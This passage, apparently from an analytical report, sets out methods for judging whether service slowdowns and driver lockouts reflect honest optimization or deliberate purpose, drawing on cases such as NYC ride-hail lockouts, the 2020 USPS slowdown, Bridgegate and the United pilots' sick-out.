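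The attorney general did not have to prove a bad motive. The suit accepted that companies may change their operations to protect employees, but argued that they must tell customers when service suffers. Nobody appears to have alleged that Amazon wanted the residents to do anything differently. If the allegations are right, Amazon accepted slower service as a side effect and concealed it, but did not coerce the residents.

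Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026 and settled the District's case that October. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reprints the attorney general's announcement that Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees, nearly half of what the affected customers paid during the exclusion, and pay $1 million in penalties. The settlement also includes safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions about Prime if Amazon excludes an area again.

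Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Prime Two-Day Delivery Deception Consumer Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington State dismissed the customers' private lawsuit on March 6, 2026, but allowed them to amend their complaint. According to Top Class Actions (2026), the judge found that the customers had not identified any promise of two-day delivery at a particular frequency or shown that Amazon's statements caused their loss. The judge also found that some still subscribed even though they knew about the slow deliveries. At a hearing in October 2025, the judge had pointed to data suggesting that packages sometimes take more than two days wherever the customer lives, according to Law360's *King et al v. Amazon.com Services LLC*.

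The judge could accept that the two ZIP codes had slower service. About a quarter of packages across the District took longer than two days in 2023, so the customers needed a promise that covered the difference between two-day delivery rates of 74% and 25%.

### The Postal Service slowdown of 2020

A dispute over American mail in the summer of 2020 centred on political motive. Louis DeJoy, a logistics executive and Republican donor, became postmaster general that June. In July, the Postal Service cut back late and extra truck trips and pressed for trucks to leave on schedule. Employees were told in a notice that they might see mail left behind on workroom floors and loading docks.

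A rule that trucks must leave on time can easily slow the mail. Suppose 500 of a truck's 10,000 letters are not ready at departure time. Holding the truck for 20 minutes delays all 10,000 letters, which adds up to about 3,300 letter-hours, and many of them would still arrive on the right day. Sending the truck on time and leaving the 500 for the next day's truck causes 12,000 letter-hours of delay. This improves the punctuality record but makes the service worse, even though each departure complies with the schedule.

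In August, a congressional committee published internal figures showing that on-time delivery of first-class mail had fallen by about eight percentage points. In October, the Postal Service's inspector general reported that performance had dropped significantly beginning in July, when the changes took effect. The inspector general concluded that the transport changes and dozens of other cost-cutting measures, combined with staff shortages caused by the pandemic, had harmed service nationally.

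The pandemic makes it hard to say how much of the fall was due to the cuts in truck trips. The policy was national, so there was no unaffected region for comparison. An analyst could instead compare sorting centres that had similar staff absences but cut different numbers of trips. If on-time delivery fell much further at the centres that cut more trips, the cuts would be the more likely cause.

The inspector general also found that managers had not studied how the changes would affect service before making them, and had given most of their instructions orally. This is poor practice but weak evidence of motive, since someone might skip such a study either because they wanted to delay the mail or because they were in a hurry to save money. The oral instructions also left later investigators with fewer documents to examine.

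The Postal Service said it wanted to save money, and that June its inspector general had drawn attention to the cost of late and extra trips. But many Americans were about to vote by mail because of the pandemic, and in August President Trump linked his opposition to extra postal funding with his opposition to universal mail-in voting.

On September 17, in a case brought by 14 states, Stanley Bastian, a federal judge in Washington State, ordered a nationwide halt to the changes. Bastian found that the states had shown "a politically motivated attack on the efficiency of the Postal Service." He based this on the president's statements, the timing of the changes, their effect on ballots in earlier elections, and efforts by the president's campaign to stop states from using ballot drop boxes.

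Later that month, federal judges in the District of Columbia and Philadelphia also ruled against the Postal Service, but for a reason that did not depend on its motive. The law requires the Postal Service to ask its regulator for an advisory opinion before making a change that affects service nationwide, and the judges held that it had probably broken this law. The states needed to show only that the change was large and national, which delivery records can help prove. All three rulings were preliminary, based on who was likely to win given the evidence available before a full trial.

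Bastian's ruling also said that 72% of the high-speed sorting machines the Postal Service had taken out of use were in counties that Hillary Clinton won in 2016. Whether this suggests political targeting depends on what percentage of all such machines were in those counties. Large sorting centres tend to be near big cities, most of which voted for Clinton. If 70% of all the machines were in those counties, removing machines without regard to politics would produce almost the same result. If only half were, the 72% would need an explanation. Even then, the Postal Service might have removed machines where the volume of letters had fallen most. To distinguish that from a plan to obstruct voting, an investigator would need records of how managers chose the machines.

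## Testing the efficiency explanation: would an honest optimizer have done this?

An operator accused of slowing service or shutting workers out will usually answer that its optimizer was only being efficient. An investigator can test that answer by working out what an optimizer pursuing only the stated goal would have done. The investigator can replay past requests without the disputed rule, or run a benchmark test that compares the fleet's decisions with the best available for that goal. The investigator can also have the operator switch the rule off temporarily, then measure what happens. Any of these tests may support the operator.

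### Replaying past requests

To replay a period, the investigator needs the saved requests and vehicle positions and the exact software version. The first run keeps every setting unchanged, and the investigator checks its result against the log. The second run changes only the disputed rule. The difference between the two runs is the rule's effect on the people who complained and on the operator's stated goal.

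Suppose an operator gives district B a weight of 0.7, explaining that trips from B end far from the next customer. In the replay, a weight of 1 cuts B's average wait from 8 minutes to 6 and raises the fleet's costs by 3%. The 0.7 weight therefore lengthened waits in B but saved money, as the operator claimed. If costs had stayed the same, the operator would need another explanation.

The unchanged rerun also gives a rough estimate of the simulator's error. If the average wait was 8.4 minutes in the log and 8 in the rerun, the simulator is off by 0.4 minutes. A difference of 0.3 minutes between runs would then mean little, but a difference of two minutes would be hard to dismiss. The error may be larger with the rule removed, and there is no log of that situation to check against.

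A replay also drifts away from what really happened. Once the replay sends a car to a different customer, the car is in a different place for every later round, and the log can't show whether its driver would have accepted the next job there. It is worth running the replay in two ways. Restarting each round from the recorded positions keeps the drift from accumulating, but leaves out effects that build up over the day. Running the whole day without restarts includes those effects, but requires guessing how drivers and customers would have responded.

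People may also have changed their behavior because of the rule. If residents of B have stopped requesting cars because service is slow, the data don't include the requests they would otherwise have made. A replay of 100 recorded requests might predict six-minute waits, but if faster service attracted 130 requests, the waits would be longer.

A replay can make a harmful rule look harmless if another rule has the same effect. If a low weight and a range filter both keep cars out of B, removing only one may change nothing. An investigator who finds no effect should try removing both.

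### Comparing the decision with the best alternative

In a benchmark test, the investigator gets the operator to state its goal in measurable terms, lists the alternatives available at the time, and calculates how well each would have served the goal. If an alternative would have served the goal equally well with less harm, the goal doesn't explain the operator's choice.

The comparison should use only information that the optimizer had at the time, since almost any decision looks poor in hindsight. Small shortfalls are also weak evidence against the efficiency explanation, because software that must answer within seconds may stop at a solution slightly worse than the best. But such errors should be spread across the city. If they nearly always disadvantage the same district, the operator needs to explain why.

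Most operators have several goals, such as short waits, low costs and safety. An operator can make many decisions look optimal by choosing afterwards how much weight to give each goal. An investigator can limit this by calculating the price a decision implies and comparing it with the operator's other decisions. Suppose an operator stops serving a district at night, which saves $300 and adds 600 minutes of waiting. On cost grounds, this makes sense only if the operator values a minute of a customer's time at no more than 50 cents. If it routinely spends $1.50 to save a minute elsewhere, cost doesn't explain the decision.

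An alternative that does better on every stated goal is even stronger evidence against the efficiency explanation, because no weighting of those goals can justify rejecting it. The operator may then name another goal, so the investigator should take the list of goals from documents written before the dispute.

### New York's pay formula

The 2024 lockouts of New York ride-hailing drivers make a good test case because the companies defended the lockouts publicly and outsiders could check part of that defense. Since 2019, the city has set a minimum payment to drivers for each Uber or Lyft trip. According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the commission calculates a trip's value from its distance and duration, then divides by drivers' utilization rate, the share of time they have a passenger. The division is meant to pay drivers for the time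 they spend waiting and driving to pickups. If the utilization rate is 50%, a trip worth $20 pays at least $40.

A higher utilization rate therefore means lower minimum pay. A trip worth $15 pays at least $28.30 at a rate of 53% and at least $25.86 at 58%.

The rule in force in 2024 also had a threshold. If Uber and Lyft together reached at least 53% over a calendar year, they could calculate the next year's pay as if the rate were 58%; otherwise, the actual rate applied. A drop from 53% to 52.9% would have raised the minimum for a $15 trip from $25.86 to $28.36. According to *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (2025), the gap between 53% and 58% was meant to discourage lockouts over minor fluctuations. But it also gave the companies a strong reason to stay just above the threshold. They provided about 239 million trips in 2024, so even an extra dollar a trip would have cost them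 about $239 million a year.

A lockout raises the rate by removing idle time from the calculation. If drivers log 100 hours and have passengers for 50 of them, the rate is 50%. If the companies lock them out for 10 of the idle hours, the rate rises to 50/90, or 55.6%, even though they have carried no extra passengers. The drivers may still spend those 10 hours in their cars, waiting for the app to let them back in.

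### The companies' explanations

Uber began locking drivers out in May 2024 and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024) reports that both companies blamed the lockouts on the pay rule from the start. Some drivers told Bloomberg that their pay had fallen by as much as half. The companies also suggested at first that the lockouts happened when demand was low. Audacy's *Uber, Lyft strike NYC deal to scale back driver lockouts* reports that the city reached an agreement with both companies in July, under which Uber would reduce lockouts in August and Lyft would make its drivers appear busier.

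Bloomberg then tested the claim about low demand against its reports from drivers. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, an account by one of the journalists, reports that drivers sent more than 7,300 screenshots in three weeks from mid-August. Lockouts occurred at almost every hour of every day. Uber locked out drivers 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts occurred near places where high demand had pushed up fares.

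This is strong evidence that the lockouts were not confined to quiet periods, but weaker evidence of how many happened at busy times, since drivers chose what to report and may have been angrier about losing a busy hour. Fares rose further after nearly half of the lockouts in high-demand areas. The lockouts may have made cars scarcer there, or a rush hour may have been starting anyway. To tell which, an analyst would need to compare these cases with similar times and places without lockouts.

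Neither company denied the lockouts. Uber told Bloomberg that the pay rule left it with two choices, to restrict access when demand was low or to remove drivers from the app. Lyft said it did not use lockouts outside New York. Demand rises and falls in every city, so if lockouts happened only in New York, the pay rule explains them more plausibly than low demand alone. David Do, the commission's chair, agreed that the companies were responding to the rule, but he told the City Council that they had deliberately chosen to game the system and that the lockouts' main purpose was "to artificially inflate the utilization rate."

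Uber had a reasonable complaint about the rule's use of an industry-wide average. A spokesman said in City Limits that Uber was being penalized for Lyft's low rate. Suppose Uber accounts for 70% of drivers' hours at a rate of 54%, and Lyft for 30% at a rate of 50%. The average is 52.8%, so Uber would have to pay more even though its own rate is above 53%.

The incentive was also foreseeable. The companies had used lockouts in 2019, and the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2023) warned in *NYC Uber & Lyft Utilization Rates Rapidly Declining* that lockouts might return.

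But the rule did not require lockouts, or even a rate of 53%; if the companies fell short, they had to pay drivers more. Bloomberg estimates, in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that without the lockouts the companies would probably have had to pay tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more. An honest optimizer set to minimize drivers' pay under this rule might well have chosen lockouts, because they were efficient for that goal even though many happened outside the quiet periods the companies had described.

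### Testing the lockouts

Bloomberg's estimate came from a limited replay that applied different utilization rates to past trips. This is a good way to find what the same trips would have cost, but higher pay might have led to higher fares and fewer trips.

The replay also depends on what the rate would have been without lockouts, which is hard to establish because drivers adapt. The commission warned that drivers locked out by one company would flood the other's app. Suppose drivers in the earlier example spent four of the 10 lost hours waiting for work on the other app. The industry's rate would then be 50/94, or 53.2%, instead of 55.6%. A replay that added back all 10 hours would overstate the lockouts' effect on the rate.

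A 2018 report for the city suggested ways to raise utilization that an investigator can use as a first benchmark. The companies could admit fewer new drivers, line up a driver's next ride before the current one ended, or promote shared rides. The commission found that the companies had instead kept adding drivers for many years, and that shared rides had fallen by about 95% since February 2019. The pandemic presumably accounts for part of that fall.

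Uber says it stopped admitting new drivers in January 2024. That may have been too late to raise the year's rate enough, because a freeze works only as existing drivers leave or demand grows. But the companies could have removed the same number of idle hours by telling drivers in advance when the app would be closed to them, although less precisely, since nobody can forecast demand exactly. The goal of a higher rate explains why drivers had to log fewer hours, but not why they lost access without warning in the middle of a shift.

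The companies' records could show what triggered the lockouts. Lockouts should track the number of idle drivers at the time if the software was responding to demand, or the running average for the year if it was keeping up the annual average. If the first half of the year averaged 52%, the companies would need 54% in the second half, assuming equal hours. Under the second explanation, lockouts should then become more common even when demand was normal.

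Bhairavi Desai, who heads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, made a more serious accusation. In Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025), she said the companies had used the threat of lockouts to panic drivers into asking the commission to loosen the pay rules. That would be coercion, because the companies would be using a threat of harm to change what drivers did. But the money at stake could explain the lockouts without any such plan, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as messages to drivers that linked app access to lobbying.

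### The 2025 rules and what happened next

The commission changed the rules in June 2025, effective August 1. A company must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for at least 16 hours, except in cases such as licensing problems or misconduct. Each violation carries a $500 fine. A company can still lock a driver out for a day if it gives the required notice.

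The commission also replaced the single utilization rate of 58% with two, dividing pay for time by 53.3% and pay for distance by 68.5%. The second rate is higher because drivers spend much of their idle time parked or moving slowly, so passengers are on board for a larger share of the miles than of the minutes. The new rates raise the time payment by about 9%. They would have lowered the distance payment by about 15%, but the commission also increased the underlying amount per mile. Overall, the minimum for a typical trip rose by about 5% from the 2024 level.

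Both rates come from May 2023 to April 2024, the last 12 months before the lockouts. In the public comments included in the commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025), Uber objects that the commission chose these dates afterwards and without notice. The complaint is fair because a company has to plan, but the alternative, using all of 2024, would have included the lockouts in the baseline.

More importantly, the rates no longer reset automatically. A lockout can still raise the published utilization rate, but this lowers drivers' minimum pay only if the commission changes the rule. The incentive for lockouts is therefore much weaker, though a company might still want a high rate on record before the next revision.

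As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that lockouts have resumed, but no published count confirms that they haven't. The commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the new protections but gives no figures for lockouts. Its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) refers to lockouts in the past tense. *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (2026), given the next month, does not mention them. The commission's *Results Are In* (2026), which summarizes a survey of almost 4,000 licensees, does not list lockouts among their concerns, but it covers only some of the answers.

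This silence is weak evidence, since an agency could say nothing because there were no lockouts or because it had not counted them. The commission's new rules require the companies to report why a vehicle became unavailable, with "supply management" as one of the reasons, so the commission could easily settle the question by publishing a monthly total for that category.

Even a total of zero would not prove that the rules ended the practice. According to GIJN, Uber stopped its lockouts in early September 2024 and Lyft stopped later, apparently months before the new rules took effect. The rules may have kept lockouts from returning, but public pressure, the planned changes or a safer annual average could have ended them.

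The 2025 figures also bear on the companies' claim that they had no choice. A September update from AutoMarketplace (2025) reports that the industry's time-based utilization rate was 54.8% for the year to date. If both companies had stopped their lockouts by then, the industry was above 53% without them. Uber had been keeping new drivers on a waiting list, so this slower method seems to have worked eventually, though it may not have worked in time for the 2024 average.

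Fixing the rates may have created a different problem. Under the old formula, adding too many drivers could eventually raise the pay for every trip. Now drivers bear more of the cost of their extra idle time. *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Uber was admitting drivers from a list of roughly 10,000. Trips were increasing, so this may have been a normal response to demand. An investigator should watch whether utilization falls as more drivers join.

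Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (2026) reports a July 2026 court ruling on a law that requires 14 days' notice before a company deactivates a driver's account. The ruling does not affect the lockout rules, which are separate.

### Switching the rule off: Minnesota's ramp meters

The end of New York's lockouts is a poor experiment because too many things changed around the same time. In a planned switch-off test, the investigator chooses the measures and the length of the test in advance, records a baseline, and then has the operator turn off only the disputed rule. Unlike a replay, this test shows how real people react.

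The best-known example in traffic management is ramp metering in Minneapolis and St Paul. Ramp meters are traffic lights on freeway entrances that release cars a few at a time to keep the freeway moving. Some drivers in the two cities had to wait up to 15 minutes to get on, according to Jalopnik's *Do Highway On-Ramp Meters Actually Work?*.

Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014) explains that Minnesota's transport department was confident in its ramp meters because it reasoned that if a freeway carried more cars at higher speeds with meters than without them, total delay must be lower. When politicians threatened a shutdown, the department commissioned computer simulations and other studies that didn't require turning the meters off, but the legislature ordered a shutdown anyway.

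Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) is the official study of the result. Its researchers collected five weeks of data with the meters on, starting on September 11, 2000, and another five weeks of data after the department turned off about 430 meters on October 16. The department had announced the shutdown a week earlier. The researchers concentrated on four freeway corridors, where they drove test cars at peak times, counted traffic and examined crash records. They also surveyed drivers.

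The test largely vindicated the meters. Without them, freeway traffic volume fell by 9% and peak capacity fell by 14%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Source References*. Cambridge Systematics found that freeway travel times rose by 22% and peak-time crashes rose by 26%, after allowing for the season. It estimated the benefits of metering at about 15 times the cost.

But most of the time the ramp meters saved came from making journeys more predictable. Across the region, they saved 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay a year, but only about 25,000 hours of ordinary travel time once the waits on the ramps were included. The transport department had left the ramps out of its reasoning, though drivers lost almost as much time there as the meters saved on the freeway.

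The waits also burdened some drivers more than others. In *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (2004), Levinson and Zhang found that on Route 169, the meters helped people who travelled more than three exits and hurt those who made shorter trips. If metering saves a minute per exit but adds a three-minute wait at the ramp, a ten-exit trip is seven minutes faster and a one-exit trip is two minutes slower. Efficient routing can also send some drivers along a slower road, so such a gap is not evidence of bad intent, but a regional average conceals it.

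The shutdown also had weaknesses as an experiment. The period without meters came later in the autumn, when evenings in Minnesota are darker and roads can be icy, so the crash figure depends on the seasonal adjustment. Zhang and Levinson, in *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, found that the meters had encouraged people to move short non-work trips to times when the meters were off. Some of the difference between the two periods therefore came from who was on the road. Drivers who knew the shutdown was temporary may have adjusted less than they would have to a permanent one.

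Switching the rule on and off several times would reduce the effect of the season, but each period has to be long enough for people to notice and adjust. An operator that knows the schedule could also improve its service in other ways while the rule is on, so an investigator should keep recording the other settings throughout. Switching a rule off can be dangerous, as the increase in crashes shows, so the plan should set a level of harm at which the test stops. Ending lockouts for a few weeks would carry far less physical risk.

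A real test can also improve later replays. Hourdakis and Michalopoulos (2002), in *Evaluation of Ramp Meter Control Effectiveness in Two Twin Cities Freeways*, used simulation to evaluate metering strategies in the same region. If a simulator reproduces what happened during a shutdown, an investigator has more reason to trust it on untested changes.

Minnesota turned the meters back on in December 2000, at first at their fastest rate, and later limited ramp waits to four minutes, according to Streets.mn. From March 2002, an automated system on 30% of the meters in the study area adjusted their timing to ramp queues as well as freeway traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that freeway speeds were 5 to 10% lower in 2001 than in 2000. Traffic growth may explain part of the drop, but meters that let cars in sooner would also be expected to lower speeds. The department's *Mn/DOT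 Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that commuter support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% to about 14% over the same period.

The state kept the optimizer but limited how long it could make anyone wait at a ramp, accepting somewhat slower freeways as a result.

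## Judging purpose and coordination from conduct

A replay can show that a disputed rule did little for an operator's stated goal, but it can't show what the rule was for. Courts had to infer purpose from conduct long before software directed any fleet. Their cases include officials who gave a false reason for a decision and workers who disrupted a service without openly refusing to do their jobs.

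### The traffic study in Fort Lee

Fort Lee, New Jersey, is at the western end of the George Washington Bridge to New York City. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs the bridge, used traffic cones each morning to reserve three of the 12 upper-deck toll lanes for cars coming from the town's streets. On September 9, 2013, the first day of the school year, it reserved only one. The federal appeals court opinion *United States of America v. William E. Baroni, Jr* (Scirica, 2018) describes four days of gridlock in which paramedics had to leave their vehicle and answer a call on foot.

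The official explanation was a traffic study, and an honest planner could have wanted to study Fort Lee's reserved lanes, which the town owed to an old political deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Court Tosses Bridgegate Convictions* (2020), a defendant's lawyers later claimed that residents accounted for 5% of the bridge's traffic, though the town had a quarter of the upper-deck lanes. But many commuters from elsewhere cut through Fort Lee to reach the bridge. *Brief for the United States*, the government's Supreme Court filing by Wall, Benczkowski and colleagues, put the reserved lanes' share of upper-deck traffic at about 25%.

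Messages provided the most direct evidence that the lane closures in Fort Lee were not meant for a traffic study. The town's mayor, Mark Sokolich, had declined to endorse Governor Chris Christie for re-election. On August 13, Christie's deputy chief of staff, Bridget Kelly, emailed David Wildstein, a political appointee at the Port Authority: "Time for some traffic problems in Fort Lee." Wildstein later testified that the closures were meant to punish the mayor and that the study was a cover story.

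The defense had grounds to attack this testimony because Wildstein had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors. William Baroni, the agency's deputy executive director and Wildstein's superior, maintained that the study was real and accused Wildstein of perjury. The email is harder to dismiss because Kelly wrote it almost four weeks before the closures, before any plea deal could influence anyone's account.

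The lack of notice was also evidence against the cover story. The Port Authority normally announced lane closures weeks or months ahead. Wildstein waited until the Friday before the closures to give the final instruction, so that nobody would warn the town. He also falsely told two managers that the executive director, Patrick Foye, knew about the plan. When the bridge's manager questioned the secrecy, Wildstein replied that notice would affect the study.

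That answer has some merit, since drivers who know about a closure may take another route. But drivers would also know about a permanent change, so a study of surprised drivers would have measured the wrong thing. The study also did not require anyone to mislead the agency's managers about what Foye knew.

Witnesses also testified that the Port Authority usually studied traffic by computer modeling, without moving any lanes. Three of its analysts spent a total of 38 hours on forecasts and data for the closures. According to Wall and colleagues, one of them testified that this was not how the agency conducted studies and that much of the data was useless. Wildstein had asked only how many cars were involved and how far back they were queuing. Weeks later, he and Baroni were surprised to learn that engineers had drafted recommendations.

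The engineers estimated that the change delayed local drivers by a total of about 2,800 vehicle-hours on a typical morning and saved drivers on the main highway 966. Anyone conducting a real study would have wanted to know that result. But when Foye learned of the closures and restored the lanes on September 13, Baroni twice asked him to take them away again, saying the issue was "important to Trenton", the state capital.

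Baroni had also deliberately left the mayor's calls about public safety unanswered. This is good evidence of knowledge as well as purpose. Even if Baroni did not foresee that the closures would delay ambulances, he heard about the emergencies during the closures and let the closures continue.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed the convictions

A jury convicted Kelly and Baroni in 2016 of fraud and civil rights offenses. The appeals court threw out the civil rights convictions but upheld those for fraud, reasoning that the two had lied to obtain the labor of 14 Port Authority employees.

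Kelly then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an official defrauds the government of its property by giving a public policy reason for a decision when that isn't her real reason. Kelly's lawyers warned that, if so, a mayor could commit a federal crime by clearing snow from supporters' streets first and giving some other explanation.

In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the convictions. Howe's *Opinion analysis* explains that the federal fraud laws in question cover only schemes that aim to obtain money or property. Moving the lanes was an exercise of regulatory power, which the Court did not regard as taking property. The scheme used about $5,400 worth of employees' time, but that was an "incidental byproduct". The result might have been different if the officials had wanted the labor itself, as when a parks commissioner has city staff do gardening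 for political donors.

The Court did not accept the cover story, writing that the officials had acted for "no reason other than political payback" and had endangered the town's residents. The closures fit the definition of coercion used here because the officials harmed residents to punish the mayor who answered to them. The prosecution failed because the law it relied on did not cover that harm.

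The jury's verdict did not establish the purpose either. The prosecution argued that the lie was about whether a study existed, whatever the motive for the closures. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether they could convict someone of conspiracy if the act was not intended to punish the mayor, and the judge said yes. An investigator who wants to show that the closures were a punishment should therefore cite the email and the testimony, not the verdict. In a new case, the investigator should check early whether the relevant law requires proof of purpose. The 2020 rulings against the Postal Service that rested on its failure to consult its regulator did not require such proof.

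### Working to rule

People can also disrupt a service by following its rules. In May 1972, in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the English Court of Appeal considered a dispute in which unions had told railway workers to "work to rule". The rulebook required a driver to make sure the engine was in order. Workers who wanted to bring the railway to a halt interpreted such requirements with unreasonable strictness, but disregarded the rule against unnecessary delay.

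The court held that this was a breach of contract. According to Brightmine's summary, it treated work rules as guides that employees should interpret reasonably, and found that interpreting them unreasonably to disrupt the business was a breach. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said that an employee who "takes steps willfully to disrupt the undertaking" commits a breach.

The ruling has drawn criticism for allowing the purpose of otherwise permitted conduct to make it unlawful. Thompsons, a trade union law firm, complains in *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited*, its commentary on a later case, that Denning's judgment had "hamstrung" unions, since they had to meet demanding rules on ballots and notice even for a work-to-rule. The principle did not extend to Sunday and rest-day shifts, which the railway workers had no duty to work, so refusing them was not a breach even if the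 aim was to cause disruption.

A fleet operator that has promised a district a certain level of service can break that promise by applying its rules unreasonably, but one that stops offering an optional service may be within its rights, even if its motive is bad.

The case also suggests how to look for purpose without a confession. The workers were strict about rules that caused delay and lax about the one that prevented it, and a concern for safety would explain the strictness but not the laxity. An investigator can look for the same selectivity in a fleet. Suppose its cars apply a much stricter safety test before stopping for passengers in one district than on equally busy streets elsewhere. Each missed pickup complies with the test, so the investigator should ask why the test is stricter there and whether the operator tried to reduce the delay. A cluster of past accidents in the district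 would be a good reason for the stricter test.

### The pilots at United Airlines

American courts have examined the statistics in more detail. Pilots at United Airlines took a 40% pay cut in 2003, while the company was bankrupt, under a contract that did not let either side demand new negotiations until April 2009. By 2007 the airline was making large profits, and the pilots' union wanted to reopen the contract early. United sued in July 2008, claiming that the union was organising a slowdown to force the airline to negotiate.

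Pilots could call in sick, decline voluntary assignments and insist on the exact terms of their contract, and each act was hard to object to on its own. But trial judge Lefkow's findings in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association, International* describe how these acts combined. From July 19 to 27, 2008, more than 500 pilots were on the sick list on most days, pilots accepted only 41 voluntary assignments in total, and United canceled 329 flights for lack of crew. United presented evidence that it could have avoided most of the cancellations if pilots had accepted voluntary assignments at the rate they did before the summer of 2006.

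Among first officers (co-pilots) on the Boeing 737, the sick rate changed as follows:

| Period | Sick rate |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.4% |
| 2006 | 4.0% |
| 2007 | 4.3% |
| July 16–31, 2008 | 12.2% |
| August 1–19, 2008 | 7.7% |

United's expert testified that chance could not reasonably account for the July figures. The union called no expert to reply, but it had an innocent explanation. On June 4, United had announced that it would lay off 1,450 pilots, and people who expect to lose their jobs often use up their sick leave first. United's planners had expected this and allowed for it.

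The timing helps separate the two explanations. After the announcement, sick leave rose by about as much as United had predicted, then jumped in mid-July. The jump was statistically significant even when the expert compared it with the month after the announcement, when the pilots already knew about the layoffs. Comparing July only with earlier years would have mixed the two effects.

Lefkow notes that 65% of participants in a telephone network for junior pilots called in sick during July. This figure would mean more alongside the rate for similar pilots outside the network. If 60% of those outside pilots had also called in sick, membership would explain little.

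The union's messages connected it to the disruption. The union repeatedly told pilots to "fly the contract", a phrase that United's witnesses said meant a slowdown. It had used the same phrase during a dispute in 2000, and about 90% of the current pilots had worked for United then. In 2008 the union's newsletters began to close with a line from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* about "signs and signals". After United asked for help with the sick leave, the union's chairman sent pilots a letter, but sick calls did not fall. The letter had two sentences against misuse, followed by eight paragraphs that included long lists of valid reasons to stay at home.

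Sick calls fell once the union clearly wanted them to. United sued on July 30, and two days later the union agreed to tell pilots to stop. Within days, the number of pilots on the sick list dropped from about 475 to about 350. The union's lawyer objected that holding a successful settlement against the side that had carried it out would discourage future settlements. Lefkow treated the drop only as evidence that the union could control its members, and noted that the agreement had spared the union an urgent court hearing.

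An investigator should be equally careful when an operator repairs a service after a complaint, because the repair may show that the operator could fix the problem but not that it caused the problem deliberately. The end of the 2000 dispute is stronger evidence of deliberate action. Delays and cancellations returned almost to normal the day after United agreed to large pay rises, and bad weather or a shortage of spare parts would be unlikely to end at the same time.

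United's case also included a dramatic rise that summer in calls from pilots who said they were too tired to fly, but Lefkow did not count it as part of the slowdown. The union had been running a campaign about fatigue, but United had just started a safety course that emphasised it, and the federal aviation regulator had held a symposium on it. Lefkow could not determine how much of the increase came from the union.

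The appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against the union in March 2009. In the opinion, Rovner (2009) restates a rule from earlier cases that statistics alone are not "clear proof" that a union was involved in a slowdown, but statistics combined with coded messages can be. In one of those cases, from 2001, United's mechanics had received instructions to "work safe" and to clean their toolboxes daily.

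The union argued that 2008 had been an exceptionally difficult year for airlines, that it had not authorised the messages pilots posted online, and that its officials had met on June 11 to try to prevent the sick-out. The judges found the last claim hard to believe because the officials had given conflicting accounts of who belonged to the committee that met and when they had been appointed, and because the union did not activate its phone network against the sick-out until after the lawsuit. However, these rulings were preliminary, like those in the Postal Service litigation.

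American Airlines made a similar claim against its mechanics' unions during contract negotiations in 2019. The unions denied organising a slowdown. A federal judge in Texas issued a temporary order against them in June and a permanent injunction in August.

These American cases depend on a duty that most fleet operators do not have. The US Railway Labor Act, which also covers airlines, requires both sides to make every reasonable effort to settle disputes without interrupting service. Because of that duty, Lefkow could order the pilots' union to stop a concerted refusal of voluntary work, whereas the English court found no breach in refusing Sunday shifts. An investigator can use the American judges' methods of inference without assuming that the same conduct would be unlawful for an operator.

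### Looking for coordination in price data

Sometimes there are no messages to read. In 2019, American news reports described ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, who switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The apparent shortage raised the price, and the drivers then switched their apps back on.

In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch, Marszal and Timme looked for signs of the same behavior in other places. They used game theory to work out when drivers have an incentive to create an artificial shortage, then examined Uber price records for 137 locations in 59 urban areas on six continents. They separated slow price changes from rapid ones to try to distinguish artificial shortages from ordinary changes in demand, and found price patterns consistent with artificial shortages at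 several locations.

An example with invented figures shows the incentive. Suppose 40 drivers are waiting for 20 passengers, and each trip pays $20. Each driver has a one-in-two chance of a trip, so earns $10 on average. If everyone logs off for a few minutes and the app adds a $15 surcharge, the average rises to half of $35, or $17.50. But a driver who stays online while the others are away is certain of a $20 trip. So the plan is likely to fail unless the drivers can trust or punish one another.

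With a surcharge of $25, the drivers expect $22.50 each, more than the $20 one of them could get by staying online. Each driver now has a reason to follow the plan as long as they expect the others to log off. That expectation could come from an explicit agreement or from habit after a few profitable evenings.

Price data alone is not enough to tell whether drivers agreed to log off or did so out of habit, or even whether they logged off at all. A storm, a late flight or the platform itself restricting access could also cause a sudden spike. The study is therefore useful for deciding where to look, and the natural next step is to check the platform's login records. If 30 drivers repeatedly disconnect within the same minute, just before a flight lands, and return when the price peaks, a network failure is an unlikely explanation.

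### What carries over to software

A single optimizer can produce a similar effect without a conspiracy. United's pilots needed newsletters, phone networks and pressure on colleagues who did not cooperate, but a fleet's vehicles follow a changed setting immediately. An investigator should therefore expect to find fewer messages and fewer people who knew about the change.

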